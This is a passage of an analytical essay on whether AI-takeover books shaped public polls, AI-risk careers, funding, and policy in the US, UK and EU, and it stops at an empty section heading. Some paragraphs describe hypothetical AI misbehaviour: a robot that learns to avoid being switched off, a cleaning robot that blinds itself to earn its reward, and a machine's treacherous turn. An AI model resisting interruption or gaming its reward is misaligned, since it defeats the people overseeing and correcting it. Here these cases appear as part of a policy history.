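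The share of articles about AI that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. "Doomsday" was among the words most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015, and a 2015 article explains the fear by citing Musk and Hawking, so some of the growth may well have come from the books through famous readers. Still, only 231 of the paragraphs, fewer than 3 percent, mentioned the fear. That count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a paragraph if just one of three raters marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were mistakes. They also trained a program to find the fear of losing control in posts on the discussion site Reddit, where it rose in much the same way from 2010 to 2015. That makes it less likely that the newspaper's editors invented the trend, though Reddit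 users also read the news and may have picked up the fear there.

### What the polls found

Comparable data on public opinion about AI over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data. The best pair of polls for comparison comes from Monmouth University, which telephoned Americans in April 2015 and January 2023 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 percent (Monmouth University Poll, 2023).

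The 11-point rise between the two polls is probably real. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, and even if the earlier poll's margin was just as wide, the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points. Eleven percent of adults is nearly 30 million people, more than a hundred times the number of copies of *Superintelligence* sold worldwide.

The rise is harder to credit to the books. ChatGPT had come out two months before the second poll, and 60 percent of those polled had heard of it or something like it. Worry was also about as common among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI as among people who had heard little or nothing, though one would expect people who had read warnings to worry more than people who had not. The business books had no visible effect either. Writers such as Ford and Lee argued about automation for eight years, and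 over that time the share of Americans who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent.

The 2015 poll can't serve as a baseline either. By April of that year Barrat and Bostrom had published, and Musk, Hawking, Gates and Urban had all spoken up, so they may already have influenced some of the 44 percent who were worried. But 30 percent of the people polled had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and 35 percent had heard nothing about recent progress. Many of those who were worried were probably thinking of films or reacting to the question itself. General pessimism about AI goes back further. In 1987 another firm asked whether AI would do more harm than good, and 39 percent said it would, compared with 42 percent in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023.

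Other pollsters asked about extinction differently. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how machines able to do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person would affect humanity in the long run (*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report). Dafoe worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, but the wording was neutral, and people could choose anything from extremely good to extremely bad. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It repeated the question later that year (YouGov, November 2023), twice in 2025 and once in 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 asked people whether they agreed that AI was a threat to humanity's future (The Hill, *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could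 end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*.

| When | Who asked | What they asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | Worry about a threat to the existence of the human race | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 34% harmful, including 12% extremely bad, possibly extinction |
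| January 2023 | Monmouth | Same as in 2015 | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% agreed |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same as in April 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | YouGov (2025) | Same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov (2026) | Same | 45% |
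| May–June 2026 | *The Argument* | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% said likely |

Poll results on AI risk depend more on the wording of the question than on the year. In two polls taken within about a month of each other in the spring of 2023, 46 percent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and 61 percent saw it as a threat to humanity's future. That 15-point gap is larger than the whole rise Monmouth measured over eight years. Some of it arises because people tend to agree with statements put to them, and some because a "threat to the future" can mean much less than extinction. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone could reasonably be very concerned whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or thought it nearly certain. When *The Argument* asked whether extinction was likely, 27 percent said it was, and only 6 percent of voters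 named AI as one of their two most important issues.

The YouGov series uses the same wording throughout, but it starts after ChatGPT's release and has hardly moved. It does allow a rough test of one book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. Concern was at 43 percent in June 2025 and 45 percent the following spring, a change well within the margin of error of about four points. It had already risen six points between March and June, before the book came out. The polls could easily miss a small effect, but a large one would have shown up unless something else cancelled it out.

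Zhang and Dafoe's survey suggests that the sceptical books had little effect either. The median respondent in 2018 gave a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, while AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had not expected an even chance until 2061. Lee and Pinker were both telling readers that year that such machines were many decades off, but the public had evidently either not heard this or not been convinced.

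Another question, which the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021, shows more exactly when the mood changed. The share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023 and 52 percent again in June 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, just before the jump, and none of the warning books came out during it. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that between matched surveys in 2021 and 2023, Americans became more confident about what AI could do. By the second survey they had seen a machine hold a conversation, which is more persuasive than an argument that a machine might do so some day.

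By autumn 2026, the main theme of the warning books had become a common opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think the pace was too fast (76 percent versus 54), but the two parties hardly differed on human control.

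That comes close to what Bostrom and Russell had asked of the public, but it is weak evidence that they persuaded anybody. Hardly anyone opposes human control, and a respondent might have been thinking of military drones or a chatbot that handles insurance claims. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI were by then calling for a slowdown. Someone who had never read a book on the subject could easily have picked up the worry from the news.

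### The people who made it their work

Books probably mattered more to the small number of people who went on to work on the problem or fund that work. Oxford's case study cites dozens of readers who said publicly that *Superintelligence* had changed their view of the risk, including one who wanted to "change fields and work on the control problem". Oxford went looking for such statements, so they show that the book persuaded some readers but not what share of them. The case study also quotes Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker whose chief executive named the book as one of the things that convinced him the risk was important. One such reader can have more influence than thousands of others, since by 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to work on the risks of advanced AI.

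Open Philanthropy collected better evidence in 2020, when it surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might do, work meant to improve the long-run future, much of it on AI. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, asked how they had first come across the ideas behind that work. These included effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and Bostrom's writing on existential risk. The most common answer, given by about a quarter, was a friend, partner or relative. About 4 percent named a class at school or university. Rose was surprised that fewer people, under ten of the 217, named Bostrom's work. Some first found the ideas through Wait But Why, which seemed to Rose surprisingly effective for a blog, and a few of those through Urban's essay on superintelligence.

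This apparently poor result may understate the influence of a book that Oxford credits with starting a worldwide debate. The question was about first contact, not about what persuaded people, and the friend who made the introduction may have read Bostrom. Rose also chose people whom Open Philanthropy's advisers had noticed since 2017, because the aim was to learn which recent efforts were working. The survey therefore probably missed some of the people whom the 2014 book drew in soon after it came out. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had missed many people who were too recent, not recent enough or unknown to its advisers.

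Rose also asked the 217 respondents what had influenced them most. Each could name four things, and together they gave 867 answers. By Open Philanthropy's count, about 62 percent of these were general factors, such as a supportive family or a naturally altruistic temperament, rather than particular people, organisations, books or forums. Respondents then rated 34 specific influences, and none received more than a tenth of the total credit. People seem to come to this work through many small influences, and a book can be one of them.

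Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was widely read among people already in the field. In the early 2020s, 99 people with an interest in AI alignment rated the usefulness of two dozen books, podcasts, courses and other resources from 0 to 4. Roughly two thirds of them had spent at least half an hour on *Superintelligence*, and they gave it 2.6 on average, between moderately and very useful. Its total score was within a point of the highest. But professional researchers preferred that newcomers start with an introductory course and a series of videos rather than *Superintelligence*, and the book they rated highest for beginners was Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

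### How to isolate a book's effect

All of this evidence compares people who differ in more than their reading. People who buy *Superintelligence* were probably interested in AI beforehand, so finding that they worry more than other people would not show that the book caused the worry. Comparing different years has a similar problem, because films, news and AI itself also changed. The first Monmouth poll took place the same month that *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that tricks its way out of confinement, opened in American cinemas.

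An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could draw a large random sample, post Bostrom's book to half of it and an equally long book on another subject to the rest, and ask everyone the same questions beforehand, a month later and a year later. Because chance would decide who got which book, any lasting difference between the groups would be due to the book. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines worked this way, but over minutes rather than months.

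The main difficulty is that most people would not read the book. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

**n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of worried people in the two groups, and 7.84 comes from the usual statistical thresholds. Suppose 45 percent of people worry without the book, and reading it raises this to 50 percent. If everybody who gets a copy reads it, about 1,560 people in each group are enough. If only one in five reads it, the difference between the groups shrinks from five points to one, and each group needs about 39,000 people. The researchers would then have to post nearly a sixth as many copies as *Superintelligence* sold in its first six months. If reading the book raised worry by 20 points instead of five, about 2,400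 people in each group would be enough even with only one in five reading it, so a smaller trial could at least rule out a very large effect.

Translations offer an easier test. *Superintelligence* came out in 31 languages, presumably not all in the same year, so researchers could check whether worry rose faster in countries that already had a translation than in countries without one. They would need answers to the same poll question from many countries before 2014, and the effect of a few thousand copies would probably be too small to detect. News coverage would also spoil the comparison, since Musk's remark about nuclear weapons spread between countries within a day, whether or not the book had been translated.

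## What did governments make of the takeover argument in the 2010s?

Between 2016 and 2018, the White House, both houses of the British Parliament and the European Parliament published major documents on AI. All four mentioned machines that might surpass people, usually in a paragraph or less, but based their recommendations mostly on other risks. Officials' responses to the takeover argument are easier to trace than readers' because governments and parliamentary committees usually publish the comments they receive, their questions to witnesses and their conclusions.

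### One page from the White House

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The Council's staff had held five public workshops and received 161 written comments. Ed Felten, who later answered Kevin Kelly with the example of the baseball player, co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the report.

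The Council discussed superintelligence on page 8 of its roughly forty-page report. It explained the intelligence explosion much as Good had. In its worst scenario, people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The Council described the danger accurately but left out the argument for it. It wrote that havoc could follow if computers controlled many critical systems, but it did not explain why they might cause havoc or mention their goals, which are central to Bostrom's argument. It traced the fear to science fiction and to "influential industry leaders", presumably including Musk.

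The Council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the right policies for the near and medium term are almost exactly the same whether or not the concerns are justified. It said government should tackle the security, privacy and safety problems AI already causes and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which would also prepare it for anything worse.

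A confident forecast made this easier to accept. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within twenty years. Yet the Council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. In the survey Bostrom had helped run, the median answers were a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance by 2022. A straight line between those two points gives about 41 percent by 2036, the end of the twenty years.

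The Council had some reason to distrust such surveys. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and that this took forty years. But past forecasting errors are a reason to allow for a wide range of dates, which the Council did not do when it wrote "very unlikely".

### What people had told the White House

In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser used to run, reprints excerpts from fourteen of the 161 comments. MIRI picked comments about safety and the long term, so the excerpts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

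The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the researchers' association that had convened the panel of 2008 and 2009, wrote, without giving figures, that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI" as described in Bostrom's book and since repeated in the media by prominent people from other fields. It asked the government not to curtail research because of false perceptions of threat, but it also called for urgent research on making AI safer. It suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of the danger.

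Others were blunter. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, said that fears of rogue AI depend on machines becoming conscious, a mistake Brynjolfsson and McAfee had also made two years earlier. In his submission for MIRI, Nate Soares wrote that researchers instead worry that a system will pursue its programmed goals "all too well".

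Bostrom's submission was modest. It proposed four research topics that it called "shovel ready":

- **Scalable oversight.** How can a learning system go on behaving as if a person were watching closely, when people can check only a little of what it does?
- **Interruptibility.** How can designers remove a machine's incentive to resist being stopped?
- **Reward hacking.** How can they prevent it from earning its reward by a trick, such as causing problems in order to solve them?
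- **Value learning.** How can a machine work out what people want from what they do, given that people are not perfectly rational?

Two of these topics, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei and colleagues published that June. Amodei spoke at the White House workshop on safety, and the Council quoted the paper's five problems at length. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its owner rewards it for a room free of mess, the robot might switch off its own vision so that it sees none. The White House document therefore included the technical core of the control problem, 25 pages after it dismissed superintelligence, but presented it as a question about household robots.

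The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price reminded the officials that Good had tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be a gain or a loss.

### Were the right policies the same either way?

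The Council's reasoning is sound in principle. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug for either of two possible infections doesn't need to know which one the patient has.

In 2016, the people most worried about superintelligence mainly asked for research. Soares recommended against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good. He wanted incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public funding could help researchers start early on building systems that share their users' values. When the Council published its conclusions, MIRI called the recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

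The argument fails when we ask how much to spend. Suppose a safety research programme costs $100 million and brings $20 million of ordinary benefits, such as better cleaning robots. If the takeover fear is baseless, the government should turn it down. Now suppose that, if the fear is justified, the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, and that the catastrophe would cost a single year of world output, about $76 trillion. In that case the programme is worth another $76 billion. If *p* is the chance that the fear is justified, the programme breaks even when

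**$20 million + *p* × $76 billion = $100 million**

which makes *p* about one in a thousand. The numbers are invented, but they show that the right budget can depend heavily on whether the fear is justified. The Council could not avoid judging how likely that was, and it recommended long-term research without saying how much.

The two views can also lead to different conclusions about how fast AI should advance. The Council wanted the government to help advance AI research. Faster progress is better if AI is simply useful. But if AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control it, speeding up both may be fine, while speeding up capabilities alone makes the problem worse.

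British MPs heard a subtler objection that May. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, told them it was too early to settle the long-term questions and that they should not try. But he wanted near-term rules to remain sound even if AI became radically more capable, because the way governments set things up tends to last. For example, a rule that lets a company sell any system that has passed a long series of tests would suit a driverless car quite well but would be useless against a machine capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Someone who took the risk of takeover seriously would therefore write a different rule now.

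### Obama expected to see it coming

Barack Obama answered questions about Bostrom's book in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

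The Council had asked researchers what such signs might be, and they gave three kinds of answer. One was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Another was a single method replacing the many separate ones AI then used. The third was progress on specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task on others. By 2026 language models had gone a long way towards the second and third, and towards the first for office work, though not for housework. The signs arrived after about ten years, so the problem will not be left to the generation of Obama's grandchildren.

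His plan also assumes that people who can see a capable machine coming can tell whether it is dangerous, but Bostrom argued that the early signs would be reassuring.

### Two committees in Westminster

British politicians had several chances to hear the argument. Bostrom appeared before the House of Lords Digital Skills Committee on 22 July 2014, the month his book came out in Britain (*Oral evidence transcript*, 2015). In July 2017 he and Felten spoke at a parliamentary meeting on how to make AI safe, which Martin Rees chaired (APPG for Future Generations, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*).

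Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the Commons inquiry of 2016, opened its first hearing with Musk's warning about "summoning the demon". She asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for a Royal Society working group, what to make of it. Jennings replied that general AI was an extremely long way off. Later in the session, MPs brought up *The Terminator*, *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America*.

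Cotton-Barratt gave the most careful answers. He told MPs that experts on average expected an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050 and perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. When Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on checking what learning systems would do, he agreed that it would be for most technologies, since research gets easier as the technology gets closer. He thought AI was an exception because its effects might be so extreme.

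The committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day as the White House document. Its introduction quotes the 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors. The members then listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the ethical issues that needed serious attention, but did not discuss whether Hawking was right. The interim chair, Tania Mathias, said when announcing the results that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

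One paragraph does come from the takeover argument. In it, the committee mentioned work by the AI company DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that a learning system would not learn to avoid, which was the interruptibility on Bostrom's list. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute had described a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outdoors than for sorting them inside. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody wanted. Russell's coffee robot has a more drastic form of the same problem. Orseau and Armstrong showed how some learning methods can ignore the interruptions, so that the robot learns as though nobody will ever stop it. The committee presented the work as part of ordinary testing and did not mention superintelligence.

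The Lords followed with a larger inquiry, which received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Bostrom appeared in the first session, on 10 October 2017, with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. The three answered its first eight questions together, as recorded in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge recalled wanting to "dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He saw no path from current advances to conscious machines.

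In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems unless it stated otherwise, citing Wooldridge's written evidence that there had been little or no progress towards general AI. This choice of scope largely excluded takeover before the committee had weighed any argument about it. In its summary, the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real risks were more mundane, though still pressing.

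Paragraph 43 is the passage closest to the sceptical books. In it, the Lords reported witnesses as saying that media and Hollywood portrayals frightened people and drew attention to remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate problems. Their footnote on distraction cites two submissions, from John Naughton, a professor of the public understanding of technology, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Two out of 223 is thin support, although other witnesses may have agreed. The Lords cited no measurements of public attention, and Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments gave evidence against the distraction claim.

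Some witnesses also had an interest in calming the public, because they feared that AI would meet the same hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s. The Lords added that others blamed researchers, whom they accused of exaggerating what AI could do in order to win grants.

Even people who worried about extinction did not always lead with it. The Cambridge centre that the tabloids had linked with the Terminator also sent evidence, and its submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), began with the benefits of AI and how to distribute them. Rees, the best-known British peer to have warned about existential risk, called the committee's work "timely and balanced" in the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (House of Lords, 2018). The Lords later held a separate debate on superintelligence, *Superintelligent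 AI* (House of Lords, 2026).

### The sentence that shrank in Strasbourg

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, proposed a draft resolution on civil law for robots that probably contained the most alarming official language of the period. In one of its opening clauses, she warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. Unless people prepared, this might threaten their ability to control their own creation, and even the survival of the species.

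Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. By then the clause no longer included the warnings about control and survival, and said only that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term.

The rest of the resolution mostly concerned liability. Parliament asked the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and a register of advanced robots. The annex included a model licence instructing designers to build in kill switches. The most controversial proposal was to explore giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Jerry Kaplan had imagined something similar. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, arguing partly that it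 rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. Anyone worried about a takeover would have had a different objection, that legal personality might help a machine to hold assets and act without its owner.

### Did the famous warnings reach policy?

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) gives a chronology of press statements about AI by prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, and traces their effect on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Vassilis Galanos calls these people "expanding experts" because their knowledge of their own fields is not in doubt but their knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos concludes that they systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and that real experts were largely absent from the debate.

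The documents support part of this. Blackwood quoted Musk, her committee quoted Hawking, and the White House referred to industry leaders, so the warnings evidently helped put the subject on the agenda. But the fact that officials knew of a warning before they wrote a document doesn't show what they would have written without it. Mentions are also a poor measure of influence here, because officials mostly raised the warnings in order to set them aside.

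The claim that experts were missing is truer of the press than of the hearings. Russell was one of Hawking's co-authors. Jennings, Hall and Wooldridge all testified, and two professional associations wrote to the White House. Galanos recommends bringing AI experts into policymaking, but many were already involved, and in these years most of them told officials not to worry about superintelligence.

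### Oxford's claims of influence

The University of Oxford's case study nevertheless credits Bostrom and his colleagues with informing several recommendations. The university had a financial reason to be generous. The table compares its claims with other possible origins of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Whom Oxford credits | Who else was involved | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
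| A standing commission on AI (Commons, 2016) | Cotton-Barratt's testimony | The innovation charity Nesta wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" | Good, because the committee cited a joint submission by Oxford, Cambridge and two allied groups |
| More PhD places in AI (Lords, 2018) | Bostrom's testimony and his institute's written evidence | Wooldridge asked for investment in master's and doctoral training at the same session | Weak |
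| Grant applicants should consider misuse (Lords, 2018) | The same | Twenty-six experts from several institutions had just published a report on malicious uses of AI | Fair, because Oxford researchers helped write that report and the Lords cited it |
| Look at AI policy in other countries (an all-party group, 2017) | Allan Dafoe's remark that AI is both a national and an international issue | Hardly anyone would disagree | Fair, because the group quoted Dafoe, but the idea is commonplace |

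The commission is Oxford's best case, though the credit belongs more to the written submission than to the testimony. The submission proposed a commission like the one in which Mary Warnock examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Jennings had praised the same model at the hearing before Cotton-Barratt spoke. When an MP asked Cotton-Barratt whether AI needed an ethics council of its own, he answered that the planned council on data science ethics might be about the right level for now. (Oxford also dates his appearance to March 2016. The transcript is from 24 May.)

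None of the four recommendations is about a takeover. The commission was to examine the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. The closest its remit came to takeover was a duty to advise on any regulation "required on limits to its progression", which could cover superintelligence but doesn't mention it. The misuse recommendation concerns people who use AI to do harm. Oxford can reasonably say that its researchers informed British policy on AI, but its evidence does not show that the argument of *Superintelligence* did. Oxford would have done better to cite the paragraph on the kill switch, which it left out of its policy claims.

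### Jobs got a better hearing

The White House treated employment quite differently. The Council recommended publishing a separate study of the economic questions by the end of the year, and the administration released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on 20 December 2016. Its economists estimated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. They proposed more education and training and stronger support for people who lose their jobs, which is much closer to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's proposals than to Ford's basic income.

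The evidence about jobs was hardly more certain than the evidence about general AI. In the studies the economists relied on, estimates of the share of American jobs at high risk ranged from 9 to 47 percent. In Britain, the Commons committee's chapter on employment cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, also of Oxford, that 35 percent of British jobs were at high risk within ten to twenty years. A witness from the consultancy Deloitte pointed out that this estimate was based only on what technology could do, and ignored cost and public resistance. The MPs admitted that they could not foresee the outcome, but still demanded a government strategy for digital skills without delay.

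Training passes the Council's test of being right either way, but so does some safety research, as the cleaning robot example shows. Governments treated them differently partly because ministers already had departments to run schools and unemployment insurance, but none to work on the control problem.

The jobs argument soon lost favour in Washington. In March 2017 the new treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, revived the argument in his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He said that automation was destroying the jobs of ordinary Americans and proposed giving every adult $1,000 a month, which would cost about $3 trillion a year for 250 million adults, before any savings on other benefits. Musk, who had done much to publicise the fear of a takeover, endorsed him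 in August 2019. In a televised debate that October, Elizabeth Warren replied to Yang that bad trade policy had destroyed more jobs than automation had. Yang dropped out in February 2020, on the night of the New Hampshire primary.

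## Which later policies and institutions can be traced back to the books?

Officials heard the takeover argument in the 2010s and mostly set it aside. By 2023, some of them were using its vocabulary, and several people who had written or admired the books were running institutions that dealt with AI. The evidence that the books contributed to these changes varies widely in quality, so each link below gets one of four grades.

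| Grade | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Cited | The people responsible named the book or its author in the document itself |
| Credited | Someone involved said the book had mattered to them |
| Present | One of the authors took part |
| Similar | The ideas or the wording look alike, and there is nothing more to go on |

Even "cited" doesn't prove that a book changed the outcome, since people like to cite books they already agree with. "Similar" proves very little, because Good, Vinge and Omohundro had published most of the ideas before the books did.

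### OpenAI and its two famous readers

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that machines smarter than people were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, briefly makes the argument of instrumental convergence, comparing a machine that wipes people out in pursuit of some other goal to a person who washes their hands without any ill will toward the bacteria. The post also praises Bostrom's book. In a second post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* reprints, he asked governments to regulate the development of such machines. That December he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI.

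Altman gave reasons other than the book for starting OpenAI. In an email to Musk in May 2015, which became public through their later quarrel, he reasoned that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later, Tegmark gave his fictional Omegas nearly the same reasoning. In 2023 Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's popular book came out two years after that post, so Altman must have meant the essays and forum posts that Yudkowsky had been writing since the 2000s.

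In April 2026, Musk testified about OpenAI's founding in his lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their non-profit mission. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he had put in about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who puts humans ahead of the digital beings of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk contrasted a *Terminator* future with a *Star Trek* one. It mentions no book. Musk had reasons to present himself well, since he was asking for more than $150 billion and owns a competitor. KTVU's *Live updates* report that the advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed the claims. But Tegmark had already told the story of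 Page's insult in *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not make it up for the trial.

Musk dated the insult to 2015, the year after he had recommended Bostrom's book. *The control key* (2023), an article in *Time*, puts the argument with Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013. It traces his alarm to an earlier conversation with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who suggested that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk thought about this for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. If *Time* is right, he was worried at least a year before *Superintelligence* came out, and the book can only have strengthened a fear he already had. The evidence supports "credited" for what the two men thought about AI, but only "similar" for the founding of OpenAI.

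Their remedy also differed greatly from Bostrom's, which was to solve the control problem before building the machine. At the launch Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman wanted the technology to be freely available. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered with a fable. The elites of the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. A badly made bomb destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet has been destroyed.

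Someone sent Musk that essay in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to its concern about a "hard takeoff" (Bostrom's "fast takeoff") by saying that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against him. This is the best evidence that ideas from the takeover literature affected a decision at the company, although a blog post rather than a book prompted the exchange, and competition also gives companies a reason to keep secrets.

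Musk has since told the editor of *The Economist* that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He may be right, though Google and DeepMind were already working towards general AI and would probably have faced other rivals.

### Where the money went

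The strongest financial link is through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, recommended *Superintelligence* to readers who wanted to get up to speed and two posts by Tim Urban to those who wanted something easier. In 2016 the organisation's head, Holden Karnofsky, announced under the same title that AI risk would be a major priority. He called it a larger "bet" than the organisation was placing on its other areas that year, though not necessarily in money.

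The University of Oxford's case study leaves out how the book persuaded Karnofsky. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had once guessed that AI researchers had strong reasons for not worrying and didn't bother to argue with people who did. He thought one reason might be the difference between an AI that is only a tool and one that acts as an agent. He changed his mind after getting to know researchers, hearing about a conference that Tegmark helped organise in Puerto Rico, and seeing how people received *Superintelligence*. The book persuaded him partly because its success should have drawn out any decisive reply that experts had, and he evidently didn't hear one. Its influence can still be classed as "credited", but the conference and his conversations with researchers also contributed.

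Open Philanthropy's two largest grants on AI risk up to 2020 were $55 million in 2019 to start a centre for security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, and $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which came with a board seat for Karnofsky. If Oxford counted both in full, they make up 74 percent of its $115 million total. The Georgetown centre mostly studies national security. OpenAI did some safety research, but it also later released ChatGPT. So even where the book helped to move money, much of that money did not pay for work on the control problem.

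Bostrom's less popular writing may have mattered as much as the books. An Open Philanthropy officer told the University of Oxford that Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", which calculates how much would be lost with each second of delay in settling space, was an important factor in the organization's early interest in the long-run future. By 2020, half of its funding went to that area.

### Authors with institutions of their own

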